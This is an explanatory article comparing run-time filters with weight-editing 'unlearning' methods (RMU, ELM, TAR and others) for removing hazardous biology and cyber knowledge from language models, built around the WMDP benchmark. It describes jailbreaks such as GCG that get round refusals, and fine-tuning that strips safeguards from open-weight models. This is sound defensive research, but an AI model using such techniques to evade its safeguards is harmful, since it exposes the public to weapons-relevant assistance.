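# Removing hazardous knowledge from language models: run-time agent filters compared with changes to the weights

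## Hazardous knowledge, two ways to block it, and the WMDP benchmark

Large language models learn to generate text from enormous collections of writing, which include virology papers, manuals for hacking tools and histories of weapons programmes. A trained model can therefore give some answers that would help a person build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Researchers call the information behind such answers hazardous knowledge. Much of it is *dual-use*, meaning that the same facts can help a hospital's security team protect its network and help attackers break into it.

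Researchers have taken two approaches to keeping this knowledge from the wrong people. The first is to train the finished model further so that it loses the chosen knowledge. Most papers call this unlearning, though weight editing is a plainer name. The second is to leave the model unchanged and add run-time filters, which check or change questions and answers while the model is in use. Some of these filters are agent systems, which consist of several language-model calls, each with its own role and instructions.

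Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, also distinguish editing from filtering, and they criticize both. They argue that editing suppresses particular strings of words instead of the knowledge behind them, and that it often leaves a model that produces gibberish. Filtering keeps the answers fluent but leaves the knowledge inside the model, where an inventive attacker may still reach it. The researchers were proposing a hybrid of the two, so they had some reason to stress the faults of each. Which fault is worse depends a good deal on what the attacker can access.

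### From question to answer

A *prompt* is the text that goes into a model: the user's question, together with any instructions that the operator has placed in front of it. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer combines them with stored numbers of its own, the *weights* (also called parameters), and sends new lists on to the next layer. The lists in transit are the *activations*. The last layer yields one score, or *logit*, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

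$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A model uses the same weights for every question but computes new activations each time. So if it stores a fact lastingly, it stores it in the weights, and the fact appears in the activations when it is relevant to a question.

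Training sets the weights. In *pretraining*, the program predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions it adjusts the weights slightly to make those predictions more accurate. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that each fact is spread across many weights that also serve other facts, so a change aimed at one piece of knowledge can damage unrelated ones.

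Weight editing is fine-tuning with an odd goal. It needs a *forget set*, texts whose knowledge should go, and a *retain set*, texts whose knowledge should stay. A common recipe in the survey by Shankar and colleagues looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts that set of texts. Predictions on the retain set have to stay good while predictions on the forget set get worse, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. With a larger $\lambda$ the model forgets more, including things that nobody wanted it to lose. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the editing method that appeared together with the WMDP benchmark, scrambles activations on the forget set instead, but it keeps the two-part shape.

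A run-time filter involves no further training of the model. Yang and colleagues simplify it to a threshold rule. A scoring function $s$ rates the prompt $x$, and if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system removes the sensitive content from the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes through unchanged. Real systems often refuse outright, and many also check the answer. The threshold plays a role similar to that of $\lambda$, since a lower $\tau$ catches more dangerous questions but also more innocent ones. The *flag rate*, the share of questions that a filter marks as forbidden, should be high on hazardous questions and close to zero on everything else.

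*SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, sorts suppression methods by whether they act on the input, the activations midway through the model or the output scores. Developers also have two older defences that fit neither approach. They remove dangerous documents from the pretraining text so that the model never learns the material, and they fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training does change the weights, but it aims to change how the model responds to requests, and the knowledge can remain. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard and note that attackers get round it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid a refusal. They argue for editing the knowledge out of the model because a jailbreak would then gain an attacker little.

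### Suppression and removal

Suppose a public library owns a book that nobody should read. The librarian can tell the staff to turn away anyone who asks for it, take its card out of the catalogue so that a reader who looks it up finds nothing, or burn it. Only burning the book counts as *removal*. The other two measures are *suppression*, because they keep readers from getting the book but leave it in the library.

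A run-time filter stops hazardous knowledge from reaching the user but leaves it in the model, and nobody claims that it does more. Weight editing is meant to erase the knowledge, but it may only make it harder to retrieve.

The comparison is also too kind to editing in one respect. A book is a single object with a place on a shelf, and a fact in a model is nothing of the sort. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, start from this point. Nobody can locate one piece of information in a model's weights and cut it out cleanly, as one would delete a row from a database. What a developer can do is take the offending documents out of the training data and train a new model from the beginning. Researchers use that new model as their definition of success. Write $A(D)$ for the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, and $D_f$ for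 the forget set. An editing method $U$ fully succeeds if

$$U(D, D_f, A(D)) \approx A(D \setminus D_f)$$

so that the edited model matches one that never saw the forget set. Retraining a large model for each deletion would cost far too much, which is the whole reason for trying to edit.

Even deleting exactly the right data might not remove an ability from a model. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still have a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond the examples they saw. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about weapons in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. A model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis may reconstruct it from harmless chemistry that remains in the model. A filter that checks the model's answers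 has an advantage on this point, at least in principle, because it can catch a reconstructed answer as well as a remembered one.

Shankar and colleagues add a level between suppression and removal. Suppression only stops the model from producing the material under ordinary prompts. The intermediate level weakens traces of the material in the model's internal representations, but an attacker can still recover part of it. Removal, or true forgetting, means satisfying the equation above. They judge that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, given what attackers can do, and that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

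A *relearning test* is one way to check how thoroughly an edit removed knowledge from a model's weights. Testers train the edited model a little more and measure how fast the lost knowledge returns. If it returns almost at once, it was probably still in the weights after the edit.

### API access and open weights

How much any of this matters depends on how people reach the model. With *API (application programming interface) access*, users send questions to the owner's computers and get answers back, but never get the weights themselves. With *open weights*, the owner publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and retrain the model without the owner's run-time filters. Open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models, according to April 2025 data in the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

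Filters offer little protection when a model's weights are open. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that external filters are worth releasing alongside a model, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. Edits to the weights are part of the released model, but the same people can fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make that work onerous.

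Mistakes in an open-weight model are also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than three million times a month.

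The distinction between filtering and removal can matter in policy, as a definition from NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, shows. It covers models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that could enable powerful cyberattacks. A model meets the definition even if its owner provides safeguards meant to stop users from reaching those abilities. Adding a filter therefore doesn't change the model's status, however good the filter is, but actually removing the hazardous knowledge could.

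An owner who keeps the weights private can give different users different models. Li and colleagues suggest *structured access*, in which the public gets the edited model and approved virologists or security researchers get the original, once the owner has checked who they are and what they want it for. A filter makes the same arrangement easier, because the owner can switch it off for certain accounts.

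### Why WMDP exists

Comparing the two approaches requires an agreed measure of how much hazardous knowledge a system reveals. Until 2024, outside researchers had few ways to measure this. A White House order of October 2023 had called for investigation of how AI might help people make weapons, and the large laboratories were testing their own models. But Li and colleagues complained that those tests were private, often manual, and narrow. A laboratory might test whether its model could guide someone through one complete route to a weapon. If the model failed, that was little evidence about other routes, and outside researchers couldn't use the test to develop a defence.

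The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to write. Its creators came from the Center for AI Safety (a San Francisco non-profit), the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and twenty other universities and companies. They designed it to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to give developers of unlearning methods a common target.

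The version of WMDP that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The launch post, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave 4,157, and that older figure is still cited. Results from the first release are not exactly comparable with later ones.

### The threat models behind the questions

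The writers began with threat models, step-by-step accounts of how someone might use a language model to do harm, and wrote questions that person would face along the way.

The WMDP developers saw two dangers in biology: AI could put known threats within reach of more people, and it could make new ones possible. They focused on agents that spread from person to person and could start a pandemic, and gave less coverage to lethal agents that do not, such as anthrax. Their model of an attack starts with choosing a threat, continues through a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. The questions fall into six groups: dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses), research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and expanding access to pathogens. The developers deliberately added nothing on releasing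 a pandemic agent beyond what the historical questions contain, because they thought the subject too sensitive.

One objection to removing hazardous knowledge from models is that equipment, materials and laboratory skill, rather than knowledge, might be what stops people from making bioweapons. If so, making a model forget some virology protects nobody. Li and colleagues give three replies: laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen the material bottlenecks, some knowledge helps people get around those bottlenecks, and knowledge of worse biological agents increases the expected damage from successful attempts. These replies are sensible, but Li and colleagues don't estimate how much knowledge matters relative to the other factors. Readers who think it matters very little should discount the biology scores discussed below, for both run-time filters and changes to the weights.

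The cyber questions follow the four stages of an intrusion: gathering information about a target (reconnaissance), finding a flaw and making a tool that exploits it, using the tool, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. Reconnaissance has only 20 questions, while finding flaws and building tools has 1,242, or five in every eight. Li and colleagues attribute this emphasis to the difficulty of that stage, which can take skilled people years for a valuable target. Once a finished exploit is added to a ready-made toolkit, much less skilled people can use it.

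Many of the questions at this stage involve reading code or a captured network packet and working out what it does. That is closer to a skill than to a stock of facts, and defenders use it every working day. The cyber half of WMDP therefore tests something somewhat different from the biology half, even though the scores appear side by side.

### Precursors, neighbours and components

A public test of dangerous knowledge could serve as a study guide, so the WMDP benchmark leaves the dangerous knowledge itself out. Its design divides knowledge into three zones. The first is general textbook science, which a model should keep. The last is actual instructions for a weapon, which no public document should contain. WMDP draws its questions from the middle zone, which covers material that approximates the dangerous knowledge or accompanies it.

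Such material can relate to its target in three ways. A *precursor* is earlier work that the target builds on. Research on enhancing pathogens comes before the design of new viruses, so a model that has lost the research should also have lost much of what builds on it. A *neighbour* is a closely related topic in the same subject. Some topics in chemistry range from harmless to very dangerous, and there the writers collected questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. A *component* is one part of the target. A cyberweapon needs several working parts, and a model that cannot help with the parts will struggle to help with the weapon. Because some parts also have ordinary uses, the writers preferred those used mainly for attack. In general, they kept mostly to offensive knowledge, since making a model forget biosafety procedures would not make anyone safer.

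Using WMDP to judge defences assumes that a defence which lowers scores on middle-zone questions also reduces the danger from the most hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had left out of the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. They ran Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the public and private biology questions before and after editing it with RMU. Both times, its accuracy on the two sets was similar. This is decent support for the proxy in biology, but it comes from one small model and one editing method, and they report no equivalent check for the cyber questions.

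### Review and removal of sensitive items

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. In a separate screening for secrets, specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive, based on their own view of the risks, and one flag was enough to remove it immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects for sensitive content. The cyber questions did not get this extra check. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls on arms and dual-use technology.

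The resulting benchmark is cautious by design. An unskilled person could find much of the biology in WMDP through routine online searches, as its writers acknowledge for the questions on rebuilding viruses and widening access. A high score therefore shows that a model knows this material, but not that it offers anything a search engine would not.

### How the scoring works

The model sees a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then the question, the four options and the word "Answer". It gets no worked examples. The scoring program reads the logits for the next token, ignores everything except the four letters, and takes the highest:

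$$\hat{y} = \underset{k \in \{A, B, C, D\}}{\arg\max}\; z_k$$

The score is the percentage of questions on which $\hat{y}$ is the correct letter. Small changes in a prompt can shift results, so Li and colleagues used standard testing software to give every model the same wording.

Under this rule, the model doesn't have to write anything. Even if it would refuse the question in conversation, one of the four letters still has the highest logit, and the program counts that letter as its answer. Refusal training alone therefore doesn't necessarily lower the score, and the test measures the knowledge in the weights more directly than a conversation would. The procedure works poorly for filters, because a filter that returns a refusal gives no logits to compare, and whoever runs the test has to decide how to score the refusal.

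Random guessing scores 25 percent on average, the chance level, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}$ for $n$ questions. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points for biology, 1.0 for cyber and 2.1 for chemistry, which has far fewer questions. Guessing would usually produce a biology score between about 22.6 and 27.4 percent.

### MMLU and MT-Bench

Any defence can reach 25 percent on WMDP by wrecking the model, so the score should be reported with measures of what else the model lost. Two tests usually provide these measures. One is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, from economics and law to physics. Li and colleagues score it the same way as WMDP. Damage is likely to show first in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forbidden material, and an average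 over all subjects can hide a heavy loss in either.

MT-Bench tests how well a model answers open-ended requests over a conversation of several turns. A stronger model, in this case a version of GPT-4, scores the replies out of 10. (Li and colleagues give the maximum as 9 in one place, but they report a score of 9.13 for GPT-4.) This second test is needed because MMLU alone can miss serious damage to a model. SCRUB, one of the older editing methods they tried, left Zephyr-7B able to pick the right answer to a fair number of multiple-choice questions but barely able to hold a conversation. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1 to 51.2, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

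Before any editing, the four models that Li and colleagues examined scored as follows. All columns are percentages except the last.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | 83.4 | 9.13 |

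These models date from around 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, but much of the published work on WMDP uses them or others of similar size. Zephyr-7B scores only 19 points above chance in cyber, against nearly 39 in biology, so a defence that reduces both scores to chance lowers the cyber score by only about half as much.

### What a score can and cannot tell, and the place of chemistry

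Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. They do not take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to reason from separate facts to the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They add that a fixed set of multiple-choice questions can miss dangers that only appear in longer tasks, and that relying on WMDP alone could make an edited model look safer than it is. Other researchers have since disputed whether a low score shows that the knowledge is missing.

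Li and colleagues wrote 408 chemistry questions, which follow an attack from buying materials through synthesis and purification to transport and use, but chose not to edit models to remove this knowledge. They were less sure that the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. They do not say what that damage would be, but it may include losing facts that working chemists look up, since the largest group of questions, with 127, covers the basic properties of the substances concerned. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8 percent on the chemistry questions both before and after their RMU edit, which did not target chemistry.

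They draw a similar but weaker distinction between biology and cybersecurity. Most cyber knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, so removing it from a model would also hinder defenders. Some areas of biology, such as the history of weapons programmes, could be removed with little harm to medicine or outbreak preparedness. They therefore regard all three sets as useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, and the biology set as probably the best guide to what to remove from a model.

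## The case for changing the weights

The argument for weight editing is that an edited model cannot supply hazardous knowledge even when every other defence fails. Li and colleagues write that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user needs. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as "simply incapable of giving the desired answer to harmful queries".

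Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue for removing "intrinsic model hazards", their term for a model's ability to produce harmful output, rather than training the model against known attacks or filtering its inputs. Training against known attacks fixes particular vulnerabilities but often fails against new attacks. Filtering inputs reduces the model's exposure, but it uses extra computing power and skilled attackers still get round it.

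Another argument for changing the weights is that dangerous outputs are a smaller and better-defined set than the requests that could produce them. A dangerous request can be worded in endless ways, and a defence that works on requests has to recognise all of them. A developer who disables the outputs doesn't need to guess how an attacker will ask. A filter that reads the model's answers has some of the same advantage, so this is a better argument against filtering questions than against filtering in general.

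Some owners let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and an attacker can use that service to train away refusals or teach the model facts that the developer kept out of pretraining. Li and colleagues point out that the owner can edit the weights after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

The case for changing the weights depends on the edit removing the knowledge rather than suppressing it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that changing the parameters does not by itself show that the knowledge has been removed.

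### How RMU works

RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text partway through its layers. The training program compares the activations of a frozen original model with those of a copy whose weights it updates, at one chosen layer, $\ell$.

Before training, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each position in an activation and scales the resulting list to length 1. This list is $\mathbf{u}$, a random direction that stays fixed from then on. Multiplying it by a constant $c$ gives the target, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from that target:

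$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a text from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is its number of tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the updated copy's activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The double bars with the small 2s mean squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts. The loss reaches zero when every hazardous token has the same target activation, regardless of the token's meaning. The target is much longer than a normal activation, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing activations that long.

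The retain loss keeps everything else in place. For texts $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, it measures how far the updated copy has drifted from the frozen one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The program minimises the weighted sum of the two, with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the retain loss:

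$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Let $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$, and take the values that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. The target is $c\mathbf{u} = (3.9, 5.2)$. A token in a virology paper starts with the activation $(1, -0.5)$, so its forget loss is $(1 - 3.9)^2 + (-0.5 - 5.2)^2 = 40.9$. A token in an encyclopaedia article has the activation $(0.5, 1)$ in both copies of the model, so its retain loss is zero and the total loss is 40.9.

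After some updates, the virology token is at $(3.4, 4.7)$ and the encyclopaedia token has drifted to $(0.52, 0.99)$. The forget loss is now 0.5. The retain loss is 0.0005, which becomes 0.6 when multiplied by $\alpha = 1200$, so the total is 1.1. If the encyclopaedia token had drifted to $(0.7, 1)$ instead, the retain term alone would be $1200 \times 0.04 = 48$, higher than the total loss before training. Training therefore has to change the weights in ways that strongly affect hazardous text but barely affect other text.

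Li and colleagues' method changes only a small share of the model's weights. They found it was enough to compute the loss at layer $\ell$ and update layers $\ell - 2$, $\ell - 1$ and $\ell$. Within those layers they changed only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which they took to store knowledge. They chose $\ell = 7$ for Zephyr-7B and $\ell = 15$ for Yi-34B, and tried between 150 and 500 batches of training text. To remove two subjects, the program alternates between them, with one update for biology and the next for cyber.

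The biology forget set consists of the PubMed papers that the question writers used. For cyber, the team collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detailed offensive cyber content. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions themselves, so it cannot lower the score by memorising wrong answers. The retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team also prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better with unrelated material because texts close to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge RMU had just removed.

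The first release of the WMDP paper used a method called CUT, which derived a direction from "novice" and "expert" prompts and steered the model's activations towards the novice side. Further experiments showed that the method worked because it made the activations larger, and that the direction didn't matter. RMU is CUT with a random direction, and it performs equally well. This is slightly awkward for the case for editing, because CUT was meant to make the model think like someone who had never studied the subject, but it worked by disrupting the model's processing of that subject.

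### Results on Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older editing methods on Zephyr-7B, then ran RMU alone on two larger models. Each cell gives the score before and after editing. Scores are percentages in every column except the last.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
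| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 63.7 → 43.8 | 44.0 → 39.3 | 58.1 → 51.2 | 7.33 → 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 63.7 → 50.2 | 44.0 → 35.0 | 58.1 → 40.7 | 7.33 → 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 63.7 → 59.5 | 44.0 → 39.5 | 58.1 → 44.7 | 7.33 → 1.00 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU removed between 79 and 89 percent of each model's margin above chance. It lowered MMLU scores by one or two points on average, but by much more in virology and computer security. The older methods were less effective and did more damage. The comparison slightly favors RMU, because SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, and SCRUB is known to do badly without most of the training examples it is meant to remove.

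"Near random" also slightly overstates the effect of the edit. Zephyr's biology score of 31.2 percent is about five standard errors above chance. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, that score means it knows about one answer in twelve, down from about one in two before the edit. Some of the remaining above-chance score may come from questions that a good test-taker can answer by elimination.

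RMU also works on harmless subjects. Li and colleagues used it to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, and accuracy in each fell to between 27 and 28 percent. Removing economics lowered accuracy in econometrics only from 45.6 to 41.2 percent, but removing law lowered accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3 to 37.0 percent. The precision of an edit seems to depend a lot on how sharply the subject is separated from related ones.

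### Tests for leftover knowledge

A model could compute the right answer internally but not output it. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations which of the four answers is correct. They trained probes at every layer of the edited models, using half of the biology and cyber questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

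The test does not fully support that conclusion. A probe reads activations, and RMU scrambles the activations at layer $\ell$, from which the model computes all later ones. Facts stored in the weights of later layers would then remain there unused, and a probe would not detect them. RMU changes three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. Li and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and in their relearning test, fine-tuning restored an edited model's cyber score.

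Their second test is more relevant to the argument about jailbreaks. They took one biology question and one cyber question that Yi-34B refused to answer, and ran an automated jailbreak attack called GCG against the model before and after editing. The attack succeeded against the original model within 50 steps. The edited model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. This result supports the case for editing, but two questions and one kind of attack are too few to measure how well editing resists jailbreaks in general.

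The drop on the 122 withheld biology questions matched the drop on the public ones, which suggests that RMU disabled a whole area of biology rather than a list of particular facts. But both sets of questions were written through the same process, and the withheld ones may draw on some of the same papers that went into the forget set.

### Other ways to edit a model

Most other editing methods keep the two-part loss and differ mainly in the forget term. Xu and colleagues note that some also add a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

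*Gradient difference* is the simplest method. It follows the recipe in Shankar and colleagues' survey and trains the model to predict badly on the forget set, so it works on output probabilities, whereas RMU works on activations. Yang and colleagues explain in *Distinguishable Deletion* why this tends to produce gibberish. When training lowers the probability of the correct next token, other tokens must become more likely, and nothing in the loss determines which. In their tests on Zephyr-7B, gradient difference lowered the biology score from 64.6 to 27.4 percent and the cyber score from 39.2 to 26.6, but MMLU also fell from 58.5 to 44.4.

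ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), by Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, does specify where the probability should go. It puts two different openings in front of a hazardous text, $c_-$, which presents the writer as an expert on the subject, and $c_+$, which presents a novice. It then trains the model towards the distribution

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

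where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ the text before it, $P$ the original model's probability, and $\eta$ the strength of the edit. Suppose the model gives a technical term a probability of 0.4, which falls to 0.1 after the novice opening and rises to 0.5 after the expert one. With $\eta = 1$, the term's new weight is $0.4 \times 0.1/0.5 = 0.08$, before the program rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A word that novices use more than experts becomes more likely. ELM makes the change through low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices that limit how much the weights can move, in the early layers. The novice that RMU's developers dropped has thus come back, this time in the output probabilities.

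Gandikota and colleagues report that their method, ELM, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.4 to 29.7 percent and its cyber score from 44.3 to 27.2, while MMLU fell about two points. They also tested larger models than Li and colleagues did. On Qwen2.5-32B, biology fell from 82.7 to 33.1 and MMLU from 80.8 to 78.4, and on Llama3-70B biology fell from 82.4 to 33.7. ELM is also meant to keep the model more fluent when someone asks about the erased subject. Fluency was measured by how improbable the text was according to a second model, with lower scores being better. On Zephyr-7B, ELM scored 10.9 and RMU 24.8, but on Llama3-8B-Instruct RMU did better, with 3.0 against 7.4 for ELM.

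*Representation rerouting*, the method of Zou and colleagues, is RMU's closest relative. It also changes activations, but it has no fixed target. It only requires the new activation on harmful text, $r_{\text{new}}$, to be at right angles to the original, $r_{\text{orig}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_{\text{new}} \cdot r_{\text{orig}}}{\lVert r_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert r_{\text{orig}}\rVert}\right)$$

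The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the maximum stops the training from pushing the angle beyond 90 degrees. The virology token from the example above, at $(1, -0.5)$, could satisfy this loss by moving to $(0.5, 1)$, with no change in length. Zou and colleagues prefer this loss because RMU needs a lot of tuning to find the right length for its target. They trained on harmful responses of many kinds rather than documents on one subject, and they measured success by how often a model complied with harmful requests. Averaged over their tests, which were mostly attacks, the compliance rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the MT-Bench score hardly changed.

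TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), is for models whose weights other people will hold. It starts with a model that already has some safeguard, which may be an edit like those above. Training simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, which moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \text{attack}'(\theta)$, and calculates the loss at $\theta'$. This loss is lower when the attacked model has high entropy, meaning that it spreads its predictions evenly over many tokens. Training then corrects $\theta$ so that the attack would achieve less. Tracing how each step of the simulated attack depends on the starting weights may not be feasible, so TAR uses an approximation that applies the correction calculated at $\theta'$ directly to $\theta$. Relearning tests are the natural way to judge TAR because it optimises the model an attacker would have after retraining,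 rather than the model as released, which RMU optimises.

### An edit with a refusal attached

Yang and colleagues' own method, Distinguishable Deletion, combines an edit with a refusal. It uses a quantity called free energy, which comes from the denominator of the formula that turns logits into probabilities:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v / T}$$

$z_v$ is a logit, as before, and $T$ is the temperature, a constant. With $T = 1$ and a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5, 0 and 0 give an energy of about $-5.0$, and logits of 0, 0 and 0 give about $-1.1$. Energy is therefore low when the model is confident in an answer and high when it favours none. Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. When someone uses the model, the system replaces any response whose energy exceeds a threshold with a polite refusal, so the user doesn't see the gibberish.

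On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.6 to 25.7 percent and the cyber score from 39.2 to 27.4, while MMLU fell from 58.5 to 52.6. Most of the other methods in the same comparison also got biology close to 25 percent, but none kept MMLU as high. However, high energy doesn't by itself show that knowledge has gone, because subtracting the same number from every logit raises the energy without changing any probabilities. The WMDP scores are better evidence, though they have the same limits here as for any other edit.

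### Forget sets written by a model

Someone has to collect the forget set, and WMDP needed specialists to do it. Zhu and colleagues tried having a language model write the forget set instead. Given only a word such as "biosecurity", GPT-4o-mini listed ten subfields, wrote outlines for readers from elementary school to PhD level, and expanded these into 4,000 short textbook chapters. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

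With RMU on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the synthetic textbook worked as well as the expert set. Both lowered the biology score from 67.5 to 30.9 percent and the cyber score from 41.5 to 24.4. With representation rerouting, the textbook was clearly better for cyber. The expert set lowered the cyber score to 26.0 but also cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.2 to 3.7 percent. The textbook lowered the cyber score to 23.9 and left GSM8K at 47.7. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU lowered the biology score only to 49.2 percent with the textbook, compared with 27.8 with the expert set. A developer facing a new hazard could start with a synthetic forget set, but would need a good test to know whether it had worked.

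### Why published scores disagree

The same method can look excellent in one paper and poor in the next. Two teams edited Llama3-8B-Instruct, which scored about 71 percent in biology and 64 on MMLU beforehand, and got opposite rankings:

| Tested by | Biology after RMU | MMLU after RMU | Biology after ELM | MMLU after ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 46.2 | 56.5 | 32.2 | 61.6 |
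| Zhu and colleagues | 27.8 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 60.9 |

Gandikota and colleagues invented ELM, whereas Zhu and colleagues were testing forget sets and had no editing method to promote. This makes Zhu and colleagues' ranking somewhat more credible, but they also searched over many settings and edited one subject at a time. Results for RMU on Zephyr-7B also vary between papers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the edited model scored 31.2 percent on biology and lost one point on MMLU. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it scored 25.6 percent on biology and lost nine points on MMLU.

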